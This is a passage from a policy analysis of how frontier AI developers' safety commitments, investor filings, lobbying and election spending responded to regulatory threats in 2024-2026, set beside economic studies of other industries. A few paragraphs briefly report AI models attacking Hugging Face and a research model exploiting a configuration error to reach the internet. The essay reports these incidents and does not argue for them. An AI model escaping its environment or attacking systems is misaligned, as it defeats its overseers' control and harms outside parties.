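|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its escape clause | Veto of SB 1047, 16 days earlier | Hardly, as there was little time to draft a response |
| February 2025 | Six companies publish first frameworks and xAI a draft | Revocation of Executive Order 14110, weeks earlier | No, they were meeting the Seoul deadline |
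| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some safeguards depend on other companies | The same revocation, 15 days earlier | Weakly, although companies could have foreseen the revocation since the election |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | The same revocation, 12 weeks earlier | Yes, but competition explains it equally well |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds risks from manipulation and from models that resist human control | Campaign to preempt state laws, under way since May | No, the policy became broader |
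| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Executive Order 14365, 11 weeks earlier | Only as part of the general climate, since work on the change began a year before |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and adds safety reviews | Postponement of parts of the EU AI Act, in July | No, practice became stricter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays a new model | None recent | No, and the threat of regulation was rising |

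The table covers only what developers were willing to say in public, so it leaves out private decisions. A company that expected less regulation could have cut its testing budget without changing its framework, or left a promise in place because it did not expect to have to keep it.

### Stricter practice after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own model development in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it did so because its models had attacked Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had stopped some kinds of training while it improved security. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company also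 held off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber risks. The delay is also some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, six months earlier, that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like OpenAI's voluntary framework. A threshold in that framework at least contributed to the delay. However, two weeks may not count as significant, and the attack on Hugging Face might have led OpenAI to pause without any framework.

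OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, the company had resumed training and internal use under tighter controls, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

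OpenAI also changed how it decides whether to continue a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI. By November it had added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for each stage.

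Fear of new rules might also explain some of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies that same week. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website said members of Congress were also calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases the day before AI companies signed the White House Accord.

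The incidents explain the pauses better than the threat of regulation does. OpenAI stopped training soon after its models escaped, and any company would want to fix that kind of failure whatever the law required. The threat more convincingly explains how much OpenAI published about its new procedures, because a company can secure its computers without telling anyone, but it can't reassure legislators in secret. The two causes overlap, since the incidents had alarmed the legislators in the first place.

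Anthropic also postponed the public release of its latest frontier model by six weeks and limited use by its own staff, Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if safeguards were not good enough by January. The company planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train its successors.

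Anthropic delayed a model even though it had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but had become convinced that developers needed to slow down. He presented the company's measures as first steps towards a law he wanted Congress to pass.

The announcement came less than a month after an election in which many voters had turned against the AI industry, so Anthropic had reason to expect stricter rules. It also had reason to worry about its own models after the summer's break-ins. Either way, Anthropic chose the six-week delay and can end it when it likes, whereas under the old policy it would have had to wait until the safeguards were ready.

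## What companies told investors, asked of legislators and spent on elections

A developer can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes, but it has to be more careful about what it tells investors. A company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the American public, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both filed one in 2026. Companies also reveal something about what they expect when they ask for a law or pay to stop one.

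### Why a risk factor proves little

Much of a registration statement consists of risk factors, which describe what might make the shares lose value. A company can be liable for leaving out a serious known risk but rarely gets into trouble for warning about too many. Its lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, usually without probabilities. They may describe a law with a 2 per cent chance of passing in the same words as one with a 90 per cent chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts mattered.

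Specific risk factors are better evidence than general ones. Any company could write in any year that new laws might raise its costs, but when a company names a law or a dispute, or says that something has already happened, investors can check the claim. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as merely possible after it has come true, so lawyers choose carefully between "may attract" and "has attracted".

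Comparing filings from before and after a reversal would be even more useful. If a company stopped naming a law, its lawyers presumably thought the danger had passed. This comparison is possible for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which publish annual reports. But SpaceX and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares before 2026, and their first filings came after most of the reversals.

### What SpaceX told investors about xAI

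SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, named three laws written for AI: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SpaceX warned that restrictions under such laws could raise its costs, "delay or halt deployment" of new systems, or force it to change or drop features. The original May filing named the same three laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

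SpaceX told investors that American AI legislation was increasingly coming from the states, even though President Trump's order against state AI laws was nearly six months old by then. The risk factor did not mention that the federal government might preempt those laws. The preemption campaign had evidently not persuaded SpaceX's lawyers to ignore state laws. But they would have listed those laws as a risk even if they thought preemption very likely, and they had no reason to list preemption itself, because it would be good for shareholders.

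Parts of SpaceX's wording look like boilerplate. The company described what restrictions could do "if implemented", although SB 53 had applied since January. It also listed fewer new entrants among the possible harms, but that would normally help an established developer.

SpaceX gave much more detail about rules that do not concern catastrophic risk. It disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI to make sexual images without consent, a large Irish privacy inquiry that began in February 2026, and a US inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children. It had already lost access to some markets. It also warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, could attract regulators. Judging by the detail, SpaceX was more immediately worried about privacy and sexual content than about frontier safety laws. This fits xAI's decision to sign only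 the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, if xAI found those duties the least burdensome.

Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and the company warned that its regulatory environment could depend on which party controlled the presidency or either house of Congress. As an example of discretionary action, it cited the Brazilian Supreme Court's decision in August 2024 to freeze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

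### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warned about regulation in general, but its more distinctive warnings were about unequal treatment.

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Lansing, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026). It mentioned possible investigations, selective use of rules against it, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Anthropic did not name Trump in the filing,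 but Axios thought the subtext was clear (quoted in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026). Anthropic added that it expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

These warnings are specific enough to take seriously. Anthropic listed its court case over the Pentagon's label, the possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the White House's framework for testing models before release. All four involve federal agencies or the White House under an administration that had promised less regulation. The warnings are evidence that revoking Executive Order 14110 did not free every developer from federal pressure, but they are not evidence about developers with better relations in Washington.

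Anthropic warned investors that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify treating it more strictly than less open competitors. In most models of self-regulation, a company makes voluntary efforts, such as complying early, partly to get gentler treatment. If Anthropic is right, publishing more about the dangers of its models has had the opposite effect, and a competitor could sensibly publish less. The complaint makes Anthropic look good, but by writing "have", the company claimed that this had already happened, and investors could hold that claim against it if it were false.

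Anthropic also told investors that the rules it advocates would apply to it and could slow its growth, and that policymakers might not adopt them. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would let outside evaluators in, but would carry out the rest of its plan to slow AI development only if the whole industry joined. Five weeks later Anthropic announced, on its own, the six-week delay to its latest model, so even a careful reader of a filing can misjudge what a company will do soon afterward.

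### What developers asked governments for

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and called for federal rules instead. In March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

The 2025 request makes it more plausible that OpenAI had wanted no rules at all, because OpenAI offered cooperation instead of proposing a binding federal law. But it was writing to an administration that had just dropped mandatory reporting, and companies tend to ask for what they might get. The request also shows that OpenAI was still interested in state laws after the veto of SB 1047. It is weak evidence of how likely OpenAI thought such laws were, since making a request takes little effort.

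On 10 June 2026, six days after Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft federal bill, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Rozen 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Anthropic's proposed framework would require developers of the most capable models to test for such risks, hire independent evaluators and disclose safety incidents.

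Anthropic has also spent years warning state legislators about catastrophic risks. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals have campaigned as hard for state laws on subjects that voters raise more often, such as lost jobs, data centres and the effects of chatbots on children. A developer's lobbying therefore shows which rules it cares enough to support or oppose, but little about what it expects from the others.

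By September Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices its own bill, which leaked in October. Lansing wrote that it would have let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. But it would also have preempted a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

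Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language.

The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than the June statement, because it shows which concessions the company was willing to discuss. Before the midterms, Anthropic apparently thought that Congress might pass a safety law and that this would require concessions, including preemption. It may also simply have wanted one national standard, which would be convenient for any company that sells across the country.

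Amodei asked for stricter regulation after the election. In November he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The timing is consistent with a company asking for more when it thinks more can pass, but it doesn't prove this. Amodei had already written about slowing development before the election, and the summer's break-ins had given him another reason to want stricter rules.

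Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. He had made the same charge two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

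Sacks has a point about incentives, because large developers can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and a company that helps write a law can choose duties it already meets. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, not to start-ups, and a compulsory wait between models would restrict leading developers such as Anthropic. A company benefits from shaping a law to suit itself only if the law passes, so Amodei's effort suggests that he thought a federal law was achievable, whether his motives are selfish or sincere.

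### Who paid for the 2026 elections

Most of the industry's known election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The two main networks supported opposing policies. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution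 to Public First Action, which supports federal safeguards, according to HackerNoon's *Anthropic*. Twelve days later, the company gave up its promise to pause and cited the anti-regulatory political climate, though it evidently thought that climate could still change.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

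Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics when faced with hostility from both parties' voters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), his analysis found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. It also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleged broke disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, official records omit some of what the money bought.

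Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It was the group's largest spending on a competitive general election race, and Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although some of its own candidates had also lost.

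A network's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the network can raise it by supporting candidates certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

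Official lobbying reports are even harder to interpret than election spending. One report filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists AI safety alongside export controls, energy permits and infrastructure. These reports give a single total for all the issues a client lobbies on, so a developer's total could double because it lobbied for a power line, even if its spending on AI safety laws stayed the same.

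### Fear of a rule or confidence in money

Paying to defeat a rule suggests that the payer thinks it might pass. Suppose a law would cost the AI industry $2 billion, and its opponents raise $100 million to stop it. The money is well spent only if it cuts the law's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points, so the donors must believe that the chance starts above 5 per cent. But if the law would cost $20 billion, the minimum drops to 0.5 per cent, so large companies can justify large campaigns even against fairly unlikely laws.

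The same is true of money spent in favour of regulation. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the company takes in $20 million in less than three hours, so its February contribution of that amount is very weak evidence of how likely it thought a federal law was.

The donors are also distinct from the developers. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in many AI companies, and Brockman is one executive at OpenAI. Their donations show what they feared or hoped for, but OpenAI's compliance staff may have had different expectations.

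On the other reading, companies spend because they have learned that they can defeat regulatory threats by spending. The veto of SB 1047 followed heavy lobbying, and each such victory would make the next threat less credible, even if legislators were as determined as before. The fight over Bores fits this reading fairly well. Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act six months before the primary, so defeating Bores could not stop it, but could only keep him out of Congress or discourage other legislators from writing similar bills.

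Leading the Future spent $8 million against a candidate who had sponsored safety legislation. This probably didn't work as a warning to other legislators, who could also see Public First spend nearly twice as much supporting him. Illinois passed its own frontier law that year with votes from both parties.

The autumn results should have reduced confidence in campaign money. By 4 November, the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Suppose a donor had started with even odds that the money works, meaning that it raises a candidate's chance in a close race from 50 to 60 per cent. Three wins in twelve would cut those odds to 19 per cent. That calculation overstates the drop because it treats the races as independent, and a national swing to the Democrats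 decided many of them together. Most of the money in those races also came from crypto.

The table sets out some evidence that could help to separate the two readings.

| Evidence | Fear that a rule will pass | Confidence that money can stop it | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of donations | They rise as a rule gets closer | They rise after a victory | Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium on 1 July |
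| Choice of races | Close races that could change the vote on a bill | Safe seats, to build favour and a reputation for winning | A costly fight over Bores, then mostly safe seats |
| Compliance work | Continues alongside political spending | Shrinks as political spending grows | Budgets are not public |
| Requests to legislators | Milder or more uniform rules | No rules | A move from plain moratoriums towards federal replacements |

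The timing of the spending suggests that Leading the Future's donors feared state AI laws. They built their fund after preemption had failed, when the RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature and SB 53 was moving through California's. The fund's choice of races is evidence against this. Compliance budgets would be the best evidence, because a company that expects a rule will usually prepare for it even while trying to stop it, but outsiders can see only traces of these budgets, such as job advertisements for compliance staff.

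Donors' behavior after the defeat may distinguish the two readings better than anything they did before it. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Donors who feared a federal law have more reason to give now that Democrats are about to control Congress, while those who gave because money seemed to work have less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A fall in donations would still be ambiguous, because a company that feared a federal law might also stop giving if its support had begun to embarrass candidates. It would then probably turn from campaigning to bargaining over the text of a federal law, and its next requests to Congress would be better evidence than its donations.

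## Statistical studies of regulatory threats in other industries and in AI markets

Economists have measured the effects of regulatory threats in several older industries, mostly by comparing companies that stood to lose a lot from a rule with companies that stood to lose less. Much of this work is about prices, because companies can change them quickly and researchers can look up when they did.

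### Threats that changed prices and pollution

The most sudden of these threats came on 11 November 1991, when President George H. W. Bush said he would like to see credit card rates down. Within two days the Senate had voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14 per cent. The largest card issuers were then charging 19.8 per cent. Few people expected this. For *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, Stango (2002) searched major newspapers for articles mentioning both Bush and credit cards, and found none from the first eleven days of November and 140 from the rest of the month.

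Over the next eleven trading days, the largest issuers' shares fell by 10.6 per cent and the whole market by 3.9 per cent. An event study normally subtracts the market's movement to isolate the effect of the news, but here that probably subtracts too much, because newspapers also blamed the threatened cap for the market's fall. Stango's estimates of the damage to issuers therefore range from 5.4 to 10.5 per cent. These are large losses for banks that held only about a tenth of their assets in credit card debt.

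Credit card interest rates had barely moved for a decade, but they fell by about half a percentage point within a year of the threat and by about two points within three years. Using annual figures for nearly 200 issuers, Stango also found that in 1992 the 20 largest, which politicians had singled out, cut their rates by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the others, depending on the method.

Stango then looked at how share prices moved when an issuer announced a rate cut. In normal times, these announcements had no clear effect. While the threat lasted, the issuer's shares gained about 11 per cent over the next five days, and those of rivals that had not announced cuts gained 4 or 5 per cent. Investors apparently thought that one company's cut made a cap less likely for every issuer. But only three announcements fell within the period he could test, and one of those was by AT&T.

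The main reason to doubt that the threat caused the whole fall in rates is that AT&T and other large companies from outside banking had recently started issuing cards, and they competed hardest with the big banks. Stango accepted that this competition could explain a good part of the fall.

Earlier threats had much less effect. In 1986 and 1987, members of Congress introduced eleven bills to cap credit card interest rates. Most had a single sponsor, and all died in committee. In 1991 the largest issuers still charged almost the same rates as in 1982. They evidently felt they could ignore bills that nobody expected to pass, and a frontier developer could have treated most of the 1,102 state AI bills of 2025 the same way.

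Drug makers faced a longer threat in 1993, while the Clinton administration was preparing to reform health care. Many promised not to raise prices faster than inflation. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the promise jointly, and the department refused on 1 October. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, found signs that the companies had coordinated anyway. Among 106 top-selling drugs, 82 of the 162 list price changes in the six months to October 1993 were increases of almost exactly 4.2 per cent. Companies that sold more to the elderly, and so had more to fear from changes to Medicare, were more likely to choose that figure, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak.

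General inflation had been no higher than 4 per cent since the summer of 1991, so an increase of 4.2 per cent broke the promise. The only relevant figure that matched this increase was the rise in drug makers' own prices in 1992. The effect was also much weaker in the prices buyers paid after discounts, which Ellison and Wolfram had only for antibiotics. They thought the companies might have cared mainly about appearing to hold prices down.

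Companies with long-lasting patents increased their political contributions most, while those with more elderly customers were more likely to make the price promise. Ellison and Wolfram suggested that companies might have used donations and promises as substitutes. Research spending also slowed more than sales did in this period. If fear of price controls was the reason, future patients bore some of the burden of the price restraint.

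Oil companies held down the prices that voters noticed. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, measured political pressure by the amount of television coverage of the 1979 energy crisis. They found that coverage influenced what the major American companies charged for home heating oil, compared with less visible companies. It had no such influence on the price of residual fuel oil, a heavier product that electric utilities burn. Because the same companies sold both, a general rise in their costs can't easily explain the difference. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1989), in *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis*, compared domestic oil companies with foreign ones and argued that the domestic companies had held prices down to avoid government action. Ellison and Wolfram pointed out that high prices may themselves attract television coverage, which makes coverage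 a weaker measure of political pressure.

The chemical industry's cuts in toxic releases show that a threat can affect more than prices. Maxwell and colleagues found larger cuts in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. But those states may also have had stricter inspectors, greener customers and more lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from fear of new laws.

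### After the threat faded

The threat to cap credit card rates soon faded. A week after the Senate vote, bank lobbying and a White House retreat had made House approval unlikely, and by late April 1992 the trade press considered the danger small. Yet rates stayed low for years. Drug makers behaved similarly after Congress shelved health care reform in September 1994. Ellison and Wolfram saw little evidence that the most exposed companies then raised prices faster to catch up.

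If fear of a cap alone had held these rates down, they should have risen once the fear had gone. Stango thought some fear remained. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, the shares of three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11 per cent in a day, then recovered the next day after the White House denied the rumour. Competition is the simpler explanation for why rates stayed low, since a bank that had raised its rates again would have lost customers to AT&T.

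The oil companies' restraint was less durable. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, found that large, visible companies held down diesel prices when the news covered the oil industry heavily. They showed less restraint when the government was busy with other matters, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them an outside reason to charge more. Rivals' conduct gives frontier AI developers a similar outside reason to relax their own restraint, and several have written it into their safety frameworks.

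Maxwell and his co-authors measured differences in political pressure, not a threat that suddenly ended, so their results cannot show how quickly a company relaxes once a threat disappears.

### Investors and the retreat from climate rules

The 2016 US presidential election is a closer parallel to the AI reversals. Donald Trump had promised to undo his predecessor's climate policy. On election day, odds on the betting exchange Betfair implied an 83 per cent chance that his opponent would win. *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) examined how the share prices of up to 2,102 American companies responded. It distinguished between a company's current emissions and its preparations for a low-carbon economy, such as targets for cutting emissions and investment in cleaner technology.

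Heavy emitters gained, as expected. A company whose emissions relative to its market value were one standard deviation above average did about 0.8 percentage points better on the first day. Surprisingly, companies with strong climate preparations gained too. After three days they were 1.39 points ahead of otherwise similar companies. By the tenth day the lead had shrunk to 0.72 points, which could have been chance. But they gained another 1.07 points in the ten trading days after Trump chose Scott Pruitt to run the Environmental Protection Agency. Pruitt had taken legal action against the agency 14 times as attorney general of Oklahoma.

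Ramelli and his co-authors explained this as a "boomerang", in which investors expected the retreat to be temporary and to lead later to stricter climate policy than the country would otherwise have had. Two other findings fit this explanation. Preparations mattered most for shares held by long-term investors, while emissions mattered most for shares held by short-term investors. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts for heavy emitters over the next two years but not for the prepared companies, so the benefits investors saw in those companies were probably more than two years away.

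The 2020 election provided a second test. For three days, Trump's result looked better than expected, and shares in companies prepared for climate rules did badly. Those shares rose strongly once the television networks declared Joe Biden the winner. This seems to fit the "boomerang" explanation, in which investors expect climate rules to return. However, the same shares had risen after Trump's victory in 2016, while the prospect of another Trump victory lowered them in 2020. The explanation can account for both reactions, because a second term would have delayed the return of climate rules, but that flexibility makes it hard to disprove.

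If investors in AI companies think this way, early compliance still had some value after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. A developer that kept its testing team through 2025 was better prepared when California's law took effect and the White House asked for outside audits. But Ramelli and colleagues measured what investors expected, not whether companies kept preparing after the election.

Share prices can also reflect the expected cost of a bill that never passes. The Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress debated in 2009 and 2010, would have limited American carbon emissions. In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng combined share prices with prediction-market prices for the bill. For example, if a group of shares falls by 0.2 per cent when the bill's chance of passing rises by 10 percentage points, certain passage would cost those companies about 2 per cent of their value.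 Meng estimated that Waxman-Markey would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion, with the largest losses in carbon-intensive industries.

The method gives misleading results if other news affects both markets, such as a worsening economy, which can lower share prices and make Congress less willing to pass an expensive law. Meng also used lobbying records to bound the costs to companies without listed shares. This would be useful for AI, although AI companies' lobbying reports give only one spending total for all the subjects they cover.

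*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared companies' capital spending with an index of policy uncertainty. The index is based partly on how often newspapers use words related to economic uncertainty (University of Arizona, 2017). Companies invested less when the index was high, and the effect was significantly stronger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse and for those that depended on government spending.

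This supports the theory that uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, but the index combines all kinds of policy and tends to rise in downturns, when companies would cut spending anyway. The finding is also hard to apply to AI safety work, because some of the measures that are most expensive to undo, such as tighter security, take so long to put in place that companies can't delay starting them.

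### Share prices and the AI reversals

Zvi Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement in big technology shares on 17 September 2024, when the odds on SB 1047 fell from 46 to 20 per cent on Polymarket. Meng's method can be used to estimate how much the bill would have had to cost a company for the effect to be noticeable. If ordinary news moves the value of a $2 trillion company by 1 per cent a day, or $20 billion, a movement of less than $40 billion would be hard to tell from chance. Since the odds changed by 26 points, the bill would have had to reduce that company's value by about $150 billion for its effect to stand out. Averaging over four such companies would at best halve that figure. The flat share prices are therefore consistent with either a moderate burden or none.

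OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no listed shares of their own during the first reversals. Investors value a private company only when it raises money or someone sells a stake, which may happen months before or after a vote. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have listed shares, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so a rule on frontier models could double the cost of their safety testing without visibly changing their profits. An event study of the AI reversals would therefore mostly measure companies that were least relevant to the question or least affected by the rules.

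The dates cause further trouble, since other news arrived at nearly the same time.

| Date | Event | Why share prices are hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Odds on SB 1047 fall | The Federal Reserve made a large cut in interest rates the next day |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | It was a Sunday, and bettors already thought a veto likely |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | US stock markets were closed for a holiday, and DeepSeek released R1 the same day |
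| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill, with its large tax cuts, the same day |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission proposes the delay | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported its quarterly results that evening |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress | Investors were also worried about the financing of AI and about limits on data centres |

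Prediction markets avoid part of this problem, because the payout on a bet about a bill depends on the bill's fate, not on interest rates or chip sales. Their prices also show when people changed their minds, which may be well before the official date. But each bet covers only one specified event. Someone who bet on SB 1047 in September 2024 was betting on whether Newsom would sign it, and could have been certain of a veto while expecting a law like SB 53 a year later. The odds therefore measured the credibility of one bill, while a developer had to estimate the chance that any such law would pass, last and be enforced.

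The $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares that Smith linked to the November 2026 election was large enough to stand out from ordinary price movements, but it is hard to divide between causes. A study could try to separate them by comparing different kinds of company, as Erfle and McMillan compared two kinds of oil. If investors feared safety rules, companies that train models should have lost more than companies that only use them. If they feared limits on data centres, chip makers and builders should have lost most. If they feared a shortage of finance, the companies with the most debt should have lost most.

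Even that comparison would not fully separate the causes. A safety law that slowed the training of new models would also reduce demand for chips, so a chip maker's shares could fall even if the law placed no duties on it. A developer's shares could fall because a data centre where it had planned to rent computing power might no longer open.

### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to hold for AI is that companies respond most in what the public can see. Oil companies restrained heating oil prices, and drug makers restrained list prices. A frontier developer's published safety framework is comparable to a list price, while how thoroughly it tests a model and how well it protects the weights are comparable to the price people actually pay. On this evidence, a credible threat should improve the published framework more than the testing, and a study that relied on frameworks alone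 would overestimate the threat's effect.

Card issuers also knew exactly what would satisfy Congress. A bank could cut its interest rate by two points and announce it the same day, and any senator could verify the cut. AI developers have no comparable measure of safety. Anthropic has admitted that its own tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so legislators have little chance of telling from outside whether a developer has become safer. This makes it easier for developers to try to ward off a law with paperwork than to do so by improving safety.

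The biggest difference between the credit card and AI markets is the effect of competition. In the card market, competition and the threat of regulation both pushed rates down, so rates could stay low after Congress had lost interest. Among AI developers, competition rewards whoever releases a stronger model first, while the threat of regulation pushes for more testing and delay. If the threat goes away, nothing in the market replaces it. Some customers pay for reliability and security, but mostly to avoid failures that would hurt them, not a catastrophe that would mainly hurt other people. I therefore expect a reversal to undo more early compliance in AI than it did in credit cards.

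Card issuers also gained when a rival cut its rates, which gives each company a reason to leave the concessions to others. The drug makers tried to solve this with a joint promise, and the frontier developers did something similar at the Seoul summit. There are so few frontier developers that each can see whether the others keep their promises. But the Justice Department's refusal in 1993 shows that competition law can obstruct coordination even when an industry says it is acting in the public interest. Developers that agreed to delay their models could face the same objection.

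AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. The threat to card issuers lasted about five months, and the product did not change in that time. SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047, and by then developers were selling much more capable models, with new risks to test for. A researcher who found more safety testing in 2026 than in 2024 would have to work out how much of the increase came from the law and how much from the newer models.

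To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need a comparison group of developers that the law affected less. California's $500 million annual revenue threshold might provide one, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers above it. If developers just above the threshold improved their testing more than those just below, the law would be a plausible cause. But very few companies that train frontier models are near the threshold, and a developer just below it probably hopes to cross it soon, so it also has a reason to prepare.
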